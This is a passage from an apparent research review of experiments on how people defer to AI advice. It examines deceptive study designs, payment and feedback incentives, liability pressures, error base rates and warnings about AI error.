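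Psychologists who defend deception argue that some important situations, such as emergencies, rarely arise when a researcher is present, and that people behave differently if they know what the researcher is watching for. The American Psychological Association allows deception only if a study's value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. Researchers normally explain the deception in a debriefing. Hertwig and Ortmann doubt that psychologists treat deception as a last resort. They found that 63 of the 117 studies in one leading social psychology journal in 2002 used it.

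Researchers across disciplines generally agree that giving false information is deception but withholding information is not. By that definition, an experimenter can plant errors without deceiving anyone, even though measuring deference requires hiding from participants which advice is wrong.

| What the researchers do | What participants don't know | Is it a false statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose questions on which a real model fails | The questions are unusually hard for the model | No |
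| Secretly instruct a real model to give wrong answers | The model is following those instructions | Only if they present it as trying to help |
| Call an average an algorithm (Logg and colleagues) | The algorithm only averaged people's guesses | Not literally |
| Alter a real model's recommendations and present them as its own (Pesapane's team) | Some of the recommendations are not the model's | Yes |
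| Present their own advice as an AI's (Buçinca and colleagues) | No AI looked at the images | Yes |
| Overstate the AI's accuracy (Rastogi and colleagues) | The AI is wrong more often than they stated | Yes |

Hertwig and Ortmann suggest another definition, under which participants have been deceived if they feel misled once they know everything. Some of the practices that involve no false statement might count as deception under this definition, and researchers could find out by asking participants during the debriefing.

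The evidence that deception spoils later experiments is suggestive but mostly old. In the nine studies Hertwig and Ortmann found, people who had been deceived themselves tended to behave differently afterwards, though not on every measure. The effect may depend on how similar the experiments are. Hearing about deception may sometimes have an effect too. In 1987 a juror in a mock trial had a real epileptic seizure, and three of the five other jurors wondered whether it was staged. The only one who helped promptly had never taken a psychology course. Participants in a study of AI advice could similarly take a model's real mistake for a planted one.

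Psychology departments partly protect themselves by recruiting new students every year. A survey of 242 American departments in 1989 found that 93.4% recruited from introductory courses. Online platforms don't have this regular turnover. Collins points out that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where Buçinca and colleagues found their participants, spend their days taking part in studies. He asks how repeated debriefings affect their behaviour but doesn't claim to know. If these workers learn to expect deception, they will probably defer less than people who use AI at work, at least where suspicion makes them reject advice. Researchers who don't deceive participants are also affected, perhaps more so, because they have less reason to ask about suspicion.

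Debriefing is less dependable online. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* points out that participants who close the browser window early never receive it. They may leave a study of medical advice still believing a planted error. A debriefing would correct that belief, but it would also reveal that the researchers had misled them, which might teach them to distrust the next study.

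### Real models and their mistakes

Collins thinks researchers have less excuse for simulated AI now that language models make it easy to put a working system into an experiment. Some researchers did so before it was easy, and he praises Lai and colleagues, who in 2022 built a model to classify online comments and highlight the words behind each decision. With a real system, participants' beliefs about the AI can be true, and its errors are ones an AI actually made.

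Researchers who use a live model give up a good deal of control. A good model may make too few errors to study, and the questions it fails on may be hard for people as well. Its answers also vary between participants, and the company that runs it may change it during the study. Collins himself has seen few ChatGPT experiments that he considers useful, and few that were still current when they were published.

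Economists often use simple statistical models because they are easier to control. But Collins notes that these models usually predict so much better than people that participants should hand over the decision. Withholding some of the data from the model weakens it and gives participants something to contribute, but this works only for prediction tasks.

A compromise is to collect a language model's answers in advance, as Marcoccia and colleagues did in one of their film-question studies. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, researchers could keep one right and one wrong answer to each question and choose at random which one a participant sees. All the errors would be the model's own, the researchers would control how often they appeared, and each question could come with either right or wrong advice. The method works only for questions the model answers inconsistently,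 and it rules out live conversation. Researchers could truthfully name the model and explain that they had selected its answers, although the explanation might make participants more wary. Without that explanation, participants would probably expect the model to be as accurate as it usually is.

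## Payment, effort and the cost of a mistake

In many studies of AI advice, participants earn the same whether or not they catch the AI's errors. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on experiments with online workers and found that only 52 mentioned a bonus. Researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts, and only 12 papers discussed how pay might have affected the results.

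Participants who gain nothing by being right have little reason to check the AI's advice, so a high deference rate may show only that they were saving effort. A doctor or a loan officer, whose mistakes have consequences, might behave quite differently.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a participant wins $0.10 for a right answer and loses $0.10 for a wrong one, a difference of $0.20. If checking the AI's advice raises her chance of being right by 30 percentage points, a check earns her 0.30 × $0.20 = $0.06 on average. If she values her time at $10 an hour, $0.06 is worth about 22 seconds of it. If a check takes a minute, she is better off accepting the advice without checking.

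The value of a check also depends on how often the participant expects the AI to be wrong. If she thinks it is right 90% of the time, even a perfect check can raise her chance of a correct answer by only 10 percentage points, and the extra pay she can expect from that covers about 7 seconds of her time.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, turn this reasoning into a general rule. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem herself. She gains γ if the final answer is right and loses β if it is wrong, and solving the problem costs her effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability *P*(AI) and she is right with probability *P*(H), accepting is the better choice when

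*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

If a person wins $0.10 for a right answer, loses $0.10 for a wrong one, and values the effort saved by accepting advice at $0.06, she should accept advice from an AI that is up to 30 percentage points less accurate than she is. If she would be right 80% of the time on her own, the AI needs to be right only half of the time. If she stood to win or lose $10 instead, she should accept only if the AI was at most 0.3 percentage points less accurate than she was.

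Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, because she accepts advice that is worse than her own judgement would be. But she makes the best choice under the payment rule. If the model described participants well, researchers could remove most of the deference by paying more for right answers or by making the advice easier to check.

### Pay combined with feedback

Shaw and Nave tested this in their third study, with 450 online participants. One group earned $0.20 for each right answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The control group got neither pay nor feedback. When participants consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, the group with pay and feedback rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the control group. The group with pay and feedback also followed right answers slightly more often (92.2% against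 87.6%), so they had not simply become less willing to follow the chatbot.

Pay and feedback could each have produced this result. Pay gives participants a reason to check the chatbot's answers, while feedback shows them that it makes mistakes. Someone who copies an answer and then learns it was wrong has more reason to doubt the chatbot than someone who never learns her results. To separate the two effects, researchers would need two more groups, one with only pay and one with only feedback.

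Closer checking of the chatbot may also explain little of the rise in rejection, since pay and feedback helped a great deal even on the one puzzle each participant did without the chatbot.

| Share of right answers | Control group | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

With pay and feedback, rejection of wrong advice rose by about 22 points, but accuracy without the chatbot also rose. Participants may have thought harder about every puzzle, so that fewer would have made the tempting mistake whatever the chatbot said. Compared with working alone, having a wrong chatbot available lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the control group and about 19 in the paid group. On these figures, pay and feedback lowered the deference rate without reducing the harm from bad advice,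 although the baseline is weak because it rests on one puzzle per person.

A time limit makes checking harder, and it reduced how often participants corrected faulty advice. In their second study, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. When the chatbot they consulted was wrong, these participants rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 6.2% of the time, compared with 19.7% across all three studies.

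### Ten cents won or lost

The film-question experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* test the effect of money more cleanly, because the researchers varied it separately. Studies 2 to 4 had between 812 and 853 participants each. Half won $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Each cell below gives the figure without money at stake, then the figure with it.

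| | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice, out of six | 5.44 → 4.93 | 5.27 → 4.53 | Advice shown automatically |
| Right answers with AI | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |
| Right answers without AI | 28% → 33% | 28% → 27% | 27% → 27% |
| "I don't know" with AI | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |
| "I don't know" without AI | 17% → 21% | 32% → 41% | 35% → 39% |

Even a ten-cent payment made people ask for advice less often, and in all three studies people with AI got more questions right when they were paid. (One sentence in the paper attributes the Study 4 gain to people without AI, but the figures show the reverse.) Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere. But if many paid participants had used a search engine, people without AI should have improved too, and in Studies 3 and 4 they didn't. Participants' existing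 doubts about the AI are a more likely explanation.

Putting money at stake only slightly increased "I don't know" answers when AI was available, and they remained far less common than without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would increase these answers, but by less when AI was available. None of the three studies supported the second part of that prediction. In Study 3, for example, money raised the share of "I don't know" answers by nine percentage points without AI and by six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

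Under the rules of Study 3, an average participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for one without it. A participant who said "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing.

But answering is a good bet for anyone who thinks she is more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 2, participants who had both access to the AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If they meant this as a probability, they expected to gain almost five cents per answer. The penalty apparently gave most of them no reason to withhold an answer. This suggests that misplaced belief in the AI explains more of their behaviour than unwillingness to make an effort.

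### When bonuses change little

Other researchers have offered money and found no benefit. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures that a simulated AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong. Half of the workers learned beforehand that the most accurate 10% would receive an extra £0.75. The offer had no meaningful effect on their accuracy or on how many errors they missed.

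By the calculation above, this bonus was worth very little. A worker with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence from it. If extra care doubled her chance, she would gain another 7.5 pence. At £10 an hour, that pays for 27 seconds of work spread over ten tables, and workers already spent 48 seconds or more on a typical table. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, but also that the workers may already have been doing their best. Some had written to the researchers to say they cared about the task.

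A small change in effort affected the workers' behaviour, although money made no difference. Half of them had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those who had to type marked fewer suggestions as wrong and missed more errors. Their overall accuracy was no lower, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. This gives the objection about effort some support.

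The workers' success also depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Higher pay can't help workers correct an error if they don't know how.

Lack of ability probably also explains the results in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, where Haduong and Smith offered much larger sums. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice that was wrong half of the time. They earned $0.50 for each right answer, and on a third of the reviews they also lost $0.80 for each wrong one. On those reviews, a right answer left them $1.30 better off than a wrong one, so a check that raised their chance of being right by 30 percentage points would have been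 worth more than two minutes of their time at $10 an hour.

The threat of a loss made participants spend 40% longer on their first answers and 10% longer considering the advice. But people working alone get only about 55% of these reviews right, close to chance, and participants received no feedback after two practice reviews. The extra time did not help them keep right answers when the AI contradicted them. They kept slightly fewer on average, although the difference was not statistically significant.

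Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, offered to double the pay of online workers who were checking the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini model. To get the bonus, a worker had to complete at least six ratings and be right on at least 80% of them. On sentences where the AI fact-checker had low confidence, workers without assistance were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it. Those who saw the AI's search results and the evidence it selected were right 73.3% of the time without the bonus and 72.4% with it. The bonus did not significantly change accuracy in either group.

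The threshold may explain part of this. A worker who usually gets 70% of sentences right can miss the bonus even after trying much harder, and one who usually gets 90% right would earn it without extra effort. Jain and colleagues also cite Vasconcelos and colleagues for the opposite result, that larger rewards reduced overreliance.

| Study | What participants could gain | Could more effort help? | Effect of the incentive |
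|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | $0.20 per right answer and a lottery entry, with feedback | Yes, with a little arithmetic | Rejection of wrong advice doubled |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | $0.10 won or lost per answer | Sometimes | With AI, 5 to 7 points more right answers |
| Beck and colleagues | £0.75 for the top 10% | For most kinds of error | None |
| Haduong and Smith | $0.50 per right answer, with or without an $0.80 penalty | Hardly | Slower answers, no better reliance |
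| Jain and colleagues | Double pay for 80% accuracy | Probably somewhat | None |

The size of the payment does not explain these differences, since the largest sums had some of the weakest effects. Whether extra effort could improve participants' work seems to matter more. Holstein and colleagues cite research by Ho and colleagues on online work in general, which found that performance pay improves quality only on tasks where trying harder leads to better work. Payment also seems to work better when participants earn it answer by answer than when they must beat a threshold or other workers, although no experiment has compared these schemes on the same AI task.

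### Paying people to think for themselves

Researchers can also reward independence directly. Holstein and colleagues gave 180 online participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each image, participants saw the AI's suggestion and could accept it or classify the image themselves by picking from 16 categories. The researchers chose ten images that people classify better than the AI, ten that the AI classifies better, and ten on which the two are about equal.

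The baseline group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second group earned 3 pence for a right answer and another 3 pence if they chose to solve the image themselves (a fixed bonus). A third group earned 3 pence for a right answer and an extra 6 pence for solving an image themselves when the AI's confidence was low (a targeted bonus). In all three groups, the most anyone could earn was £1.80.

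| | Baseline | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer where people do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accepted the AI's answer where the AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Right answers where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Right answers where the AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |

Both bonuses reduced acceptance most on images where the AI was the better judge, yet accuracy on those images rose, partly because many participants clicked "solve" and then entered the AI's answer. Some wrote that they did so for the bonus. The measured rate of such copying was 45.4% with the fixed bonus and 17.3% in the baseline group, where it earned nothing extra. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, but the difference suggests that the bonus changed which button people pressed more than whose answer they used. Counting only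 clicks on "accept" would therefore greatly overstate how independent the participants had become.

The targeted bonus was more useful, raising accuracy by about seven points on the images where human input could help. Over all images, the gain was only one point (65.3% compared with 64.3%), and participants completed fewer images in the time available. The scheme also needs an AI whose confidence reliably predicts when it will be wrong.

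### Advice that nobody can check

In the experiments so far, each question had a right answer that a participant might have found. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) instead studied a decision about another person's behaviour, with real money at stake. People followed advice they knew came from an AI even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment. This often cost them money and harmed other participants.

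*Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023), an earlier plan for the research, described a game for two players. The first player either keeps a sum of money or hands all of it to the second player, in which case the experimenter triples it. The second player then keeps everything or returns half. Each dollar handed over therefore comes back as $1.50 or not at all, so handing over the money pays on average only if the second player is more than two-thirds likely to return half. In one round, the first player sees the second player's past decisions together with advice that supposedly comes from an AI or a human expert. Another group plays without advice, which shows how people would normally interpret the same history.

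If the published experiment followed this plan, participants had a financial reason to think but no way to verify the advice before acting on it. The researchers argue that seeing advice only once gives people no evidence that it is better than their own judgement. Participants may still have expected an AI to be good at spotting patterns in past decisions, in which case following it was not careless. The result shows that people can defer to AI advice even when money is at stake, but not how much the money reduced their deference, since the abstract describes no comparison with unpaid participants.

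### Liability, blame and workload

A bonus of a few cents for a right answer differs from professional stakes in kind as well as size, because it depends only on accuracy. A doctor who makes a mistake may face a lawsuit, an inquiry or the loss of her colleagues' respect, and the severity of these consequences can depend on whether she followed the AI or overruled it.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, examined one such pressure. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They read without AI in the first session and with a simulated AI in the others. The AI was wrong on 12 images, raising a false alarm on eight and missing a cancer on four. In one session the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's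 results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would be deleted. The analysis covers five of the radiologists because the sixth doubted the cover story.

| | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered an unnecessary scan after a false alarm | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Ordered no scan after the AI missed a cancer | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Radiologists followed more of the AI's false alarms when they believed their disagreement with it would be recorded (p = 0.03). The difference for missed cancers went in the same direction but was not significant (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when its result is on file.

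This evidence is suggestive at best. Five radiologists reading eight images make 40 decisions per session, so a gap of 5.5 points is about two decisions. The radiologists also knew they were in a study and that nobody could sue them over these patients, which the researchers name as their most important limitation. Real liability might have a much larger effect. Most of the increase in errors over the session without AI appeared even when the radiologists expected the AI's result to be deleted, so fear of that result staying on record can't explain most of the increase.

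A simple calculation shows why higher stakes need not reduce deference. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question and she thinks her own answer is right with probability *r*. A mistake costs her *F* if she followed the AI and *V* if she overruled it. Overruling is better for her when (1 − *r*)*V* is less than *rF*, or in other words when

*r* > *V* ÷ (*V* + *F*)

If a person would get the same blame for wrongly following the AI as for wrongly overruling it, she should overrule it whenever she is more than 50% sure it is wrong. If wrongly overruling it would bring three times as much blame, she needs to be more than 75% sure. Making both penalties ten times larger doesn't change the threshold. Higher stakes give her more reason to investigate before she decides, but she would be readier to act on the same doubts only if the blame for wrongly overruling the AI fell relative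 to the blame for wrongly following it.

The legal risk of a mistake also depends on its kind. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* lists missed lung cancer among the most frequent reasons for malpractice actions against radiologists. An unnecessary scan is less likely to lead to a lawsuit. A radiologist who worries about being sued therefore has good reason to follow an AI that reports a tumour and to overrule one that overlooks a tumour she can see. Fear of liability could make her defer more often when the AI raises a false alarm and less often when it misses a cancer, and an average over both kinds of error would not show this difference.

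Being answerable to others can also make people more careful. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were held accountable for accuracy. But Haduong and Smith describe a survey of managers by Gazit and colleagues in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and made reliance on advice less appropriate. The survey is weaker evidence about behaviour because the managers reported what they would do. Bernstein and colleagues also used reputation, telling their radiologists that a senior colleague would compare their results. The radiologists still followed much of the wrong advice, but the study had no group without the comparison, so we cannot tell whether it helped.

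Workload also matters, because checking advice takes time and effort. Holstein and colleagues expect the problem to be worst in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where people have many cases and little time, and where their pay may not reflect the value of an independent judgement. A radiologist on a fixed salary earns nothing extra for a second look at an image, and the minute it takes delays the next patient. The radiologists in Bernstein's experiment often did their readings on days set aside for research or administration, when they were probably less tired than on a clinical shift. In that respect, the experiment may have understated how often they would defer at work, although a real mistake would matter far more to them.

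## How often the AI is wrong

People have less reason to check advice that is rarely wrong, and participants in experiments see far more errors than many people who use AI at work do. The error base rate, the share of advice that is wrong, was 13% in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues and is often 30% or more in other experiments. Researchers choose high rates mainly because rare errors provide little data.

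### Why researchers plant so many errors

If each participant sees 50 items and the AI is wrong on 2% of them, each participant sees one error and contributes one observation to the deference rate. If the researchers left the errors to chance, 36% of participants would see none. To estimate a deference rate near 50% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, researchers need about 385 independent observations, and therefore 385 participants. If the AI were wrong on 30% of items, each participant would see 15 errors, and 26 participants would seem to be enough.

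The true reduction in participants is smaller because someone who follows one wrong suggestion is likely to follow the next. If the correlation between two decisions by the same person is 0.3, researchers need 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2 times as many observations, or about 130 participants. This is still only a third of 385, which matters a great deal when the participants are hard to recruit, as radiologists are.

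| Study | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|
| Skitka | 12% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 13% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 24% |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 25% |
| Mishra and colleagues | 25% |
| *Adjust for Trust* | 29% or 36% |
| Pesapane's team | 30% |
| Rastogi and colleagues, first experiment | 42% |
| Shaw and Nave | About 50% |
| Haduong and Smith | 50% |
| Beck and colleagues | 57% |
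| Jones and colleagues, first four conversations | 0%, 50% or 100% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Nearly 100% |

How often working systems are wrong depends on which advice one counts. *ESR Essentials*, a guide from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, gives the example of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs and is cleared for use in Europe and the United States. The software detects 94% of clots and correctly clears 95% of scans without one. *ESR Essentials* applies these figures to a hospital where 3% of scans show a clot. For 10,000 scans, the results are as follows:

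| What the AI does | Scans | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a clot | 767 | 485 | 63% |
| Flags nothing | 9,233 | 18 | 0.2% |
| All scans | 10,000 | 503 | 5% |

A radiologist who checks only the flagged scans therefore gets wrong advice more often than participants in most of the experiments above, while one who relies on the software to clear scans gets wrong advice on about one cleared scan in 500. Software that detects brain bleeds shows the same pattern. According to the meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, 40 to 50% of its alerts are false among unselected emergency patients, but fewer than 2% of the scans it clears in a typical emergency department contain a bleed.

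An experiment in which half of the advice is wrong may therefore be realistic for false alarms but very unrealistic for missed disease. General-purpose chatbots also have no single error rate, because their accuracy depends on what people ask.

### Fewer errors to let through

The most direct effect of the base rate is arithmetic:

Errors that get through = decisions × error base rate × deference rate

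If people follow 80% of the wrong advice they receive, 400 errors get through in 1,000 decisions when half of the advice is wrong, but only 16 when 2% of it is. Even if people followed every wrong suggestion from the more reliable system, only 20 errors would get through. An error rate of 16 in 1,000 can still cause a lot of harm in a system that handles millions of cases.

The AI's error rate also affects whether overruling it helps. In the used-car experiment, where the AI was wrong 25% of the time, Mishra and colleagues found that participants overruled correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Overruling the AI was therefore about twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to remove one. Participants rejected 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. If those rejection rates stayed the same, overruling would remove more mistakes than it introduced at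 a 50% error rate, but at 2% it would introduce about 35 mistakes for each one it removed.

### What participants learn during a session

Those two percentages would probably change, because people who see many errors may learn to distrust the AI. That seems to depend on whether anyone tells them about the errors. In some of their experiments, Jones and colleagues showed participants the right answer after each conversation. Participants who received this feedback were persuaded 67% of the time by a model that had always been right and 21% of the time by one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants apparently hadn't learned which model to trust. Participants' reliance tended to start high and fell only when they had evidence of errors.

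The chatbot's error rate affects how to read the third study by Shaw and Nave, in which participants who received pay and feedback rejected wrong answers twice as often. If the chatbot had been wrong 2% of the time instead of about half, the feedback would mostly have given them reason to trust it.

People may reduce their reliance on an AI only modestly even when they see its errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, respectively.

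If participants bid what they expected to win, they put the chance of success at 54%, 48% and 42%, from the best group to the worst. That is a fall of 12 points, while the success rate they had observed fell by 40. But participants had to write the prompts themselves, so the bids may also reflect doubts about their own skill. Willingness to pay for a tool is only indirect evidence of how often someone would accept a particular wrong answer from it.

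### Why rare errors are harder to catch

The base rate may also affect how closely people pay attention. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine detected some malfunctions and missed others. The share it detected either stayed constant, at a high or low level, or alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine alternated. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or alternating.

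Some people in the constant-reliability groups had an unreliable routine. The result is therefore evidence that busy people pay less attention when the error rate is steady, but it doesn't establish that a low error rate has the same effect. Participants in most experiments on AI advice have only one task, which probably makes them better at catching errors than someone doing several jobs at once.

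Research on visual search gives better evidence that rarity matters. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Breast cancer is rarer still, with three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that expert radiologists missed a much larger share of the same cancers during ordinary screening than in a session where half of the cases were cancers.

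*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to examine why people may miss more targets when targets are rare. Rarity made people want much more evidence before reporting a target, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell a target from its surroundings. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, since small studies tended to report the most extreme results.

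Someone who checks a reliable AI's advice is also looking for something rare, and can sensibly want more evidence before overruling it. Suppose 60% of wrong suggestions and 5% of correct ones look odd. An odd-looking suggestion is then wrong 92% of the time if half of all suggestions are wrong, but only 20% of the time if 2% are. The same warning sign is a good reason to overrule the AI only in the first case, unless accepting a wrong suggestion would do much more damage than rejecting a correct one.

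A second checker may not help if both checkers are equally reluctant to report a target. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), both individuals and groups missed more targets when targets were rarer. In one condition, 10% of the images contained a target and individuals missed more than half of those targets, so combining more people's judgements did not reduce the misses.

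### Tests with AI-assisted images

Few experiments combine rare targets with computer advice. In *Worse in real life*, Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) used an artificial task modelled on mammography in which a computer marked likely targets. Earlier work in which half of the images contained targets had suggested that people are more likely to miss targets the computer leaves unmarked. Drew and colleagues found that this effect was larger when targets were rare. It did not occur with an interactive version of the aid, so it depends on how the computer presents its advice.

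Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, showed 152 students 300 mammograms each, 30 of which contained a cancer. A simulated AI failed to flag ten of the cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 normal images. Across four experiments, students missed more of the cancers that the AI had not flagged, although one experiment showed the opposite and the researchers could not explain why. The effect was larger when the AI displayed a verdict on every image than when it only warned of possible cancers. People seem to search less when they are told that no cancer is present than when they are told nothing.

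A third of the AI's advice in this study was wrong, but the AI missed a cancer in only 3% of the images. The overall error rate alone doesn't show how rare this more dangerous mistake was. Even so, 10% of the images contained a cancer, which Patterson and Kunar point out is much higher than the proportion in a clinic.

None of these experiments changed only the AI's error rate. When Drew and colleagues made targets rarer, for instance, they also made the computer's misses rarer. The experiments therefore don't directly show that people would follow a larger share of wrong advice from a more reliable system, though that is a plausible inference.

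Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect of rarity in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right, and they warn that such experiments may overstate the effect for workplaces without immediate feedback. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices looking for abnormal blood cells adjusted to how common the cells were only when they received feedback. Radiologists may wait years to learn that they missed a cancer, which could weaken the effect. But Evans and colleagues saw the effect in ordinary screening, so it doesn't disappear at work.

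Experiments with frequent AI errors probably underestimate the deference rate for a reliable system, at least if participants can discover the errors. But using both the deference rate and the error rate from such an experiment will usually overstate how many errors get through. If participants follow 80% of wrong advice, the rate for a more reliable system can be at most a quarter higher, at 100%, while that system may make twenty or thirty times fewer errors.

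### The order of errors

When errors occur in a session can matter as much as how many there are. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, after which their AI was wrong 30% of the time. An AI with that error rate throughout would start with ten correct suggestions less than 3% of the time, whereas one that is wrong 2% of the time would do so 82% of the time. In effect, the radiologists got used to a reliable system and then had to work with an unreliable one. Their response to the first wrong suggestion may be a fair guide to how people treat the first failure of a system they trust. Their later responses are a weaker guide, because by then any radiologist who had noticed an error had reason to be wary.

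The final conversation in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues tests a first failure more directly. Feedback had shown 24 participants that the model was right four times in a row before it argued for a false answer. Their confidence moved an estimated 46 points towards that answer, compared with 23 points among 21 participants whose model had been right only half of the time. The groups are small. The researchers also used the question each participant had been least sure about, so people may resist more when they know the subject.

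An early error can make people defer less. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) cites research by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake tended to avoid it and prefer human judgement. An experiment that starts with several wrong suggestions could therefore find little deference only because participants had stopped considering the AI's advice.

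This wariness may fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and had a hidden defect that the checks missed in the other two. Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came immediately after one with failed checks, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

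Only six participants contributed those 11 tasks. The difference held after the researchers adjusted for how hard each defect was to find, but participants fixed about 40% of hidden defects whether or not they had seen a visible failure first. If wariness does fade this fast, the spacing of errors matters a good deal. A participant who meets an error every three or four items has little time to become less wary before the next one, while someone using an AI that is wrong 2% of the time sees about 49 correct answers between errors.

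Participants may have benefited more from learning their results than from seeing a failure. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could also explain the increase. Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a hidden defect unfixed.

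### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"

People can also learn an AI's error rate from a description, and researchers can describe the same rate as a risk or as an accomplishment. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) compared these descriptions in the first of the three Deusto experiments, named after the Spanish university. In it, 175 students diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. A simulated AI gave the wrong diagnosis for ten of the 60 pictures, or 17%. Some students read beforehand that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read neither.

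All ten errors were on pictures with 40% dark cells and 60% light. None were among the first ten pictures, because the researchers didn't want an early bad impression to obscure the effect of the description. Two further experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, replaced the percentages with a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. Afterwards, participants in all three experiments classified additional pictures without the AI.

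| Experiment | What participants read | Gave the AI's wrong answer | Made the same mistake after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No error rate | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

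Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error protects people better than stressing accuracy. In the first experiment, the averages fit that conclusion, but the two descriptions did not differ significantly. The only significant difference between groups was between "20% wrong" and no error rate, and only on the last five of the ten wrong recommendations. This gives some reason to tell people about errors, but little reason to prefer one wording.

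The evidence on general warnings is also mixed. In Experiment 2, warned participants made significantly fewer of the AI's mistakes, but the same warning had no significant effect in Experiment 3 while the AI was giving advice. The warned groups followed 17% of the wrong advice in one experiment and 32% in the other, and this 15-point difference is larger than the warning's effect in either experiment.

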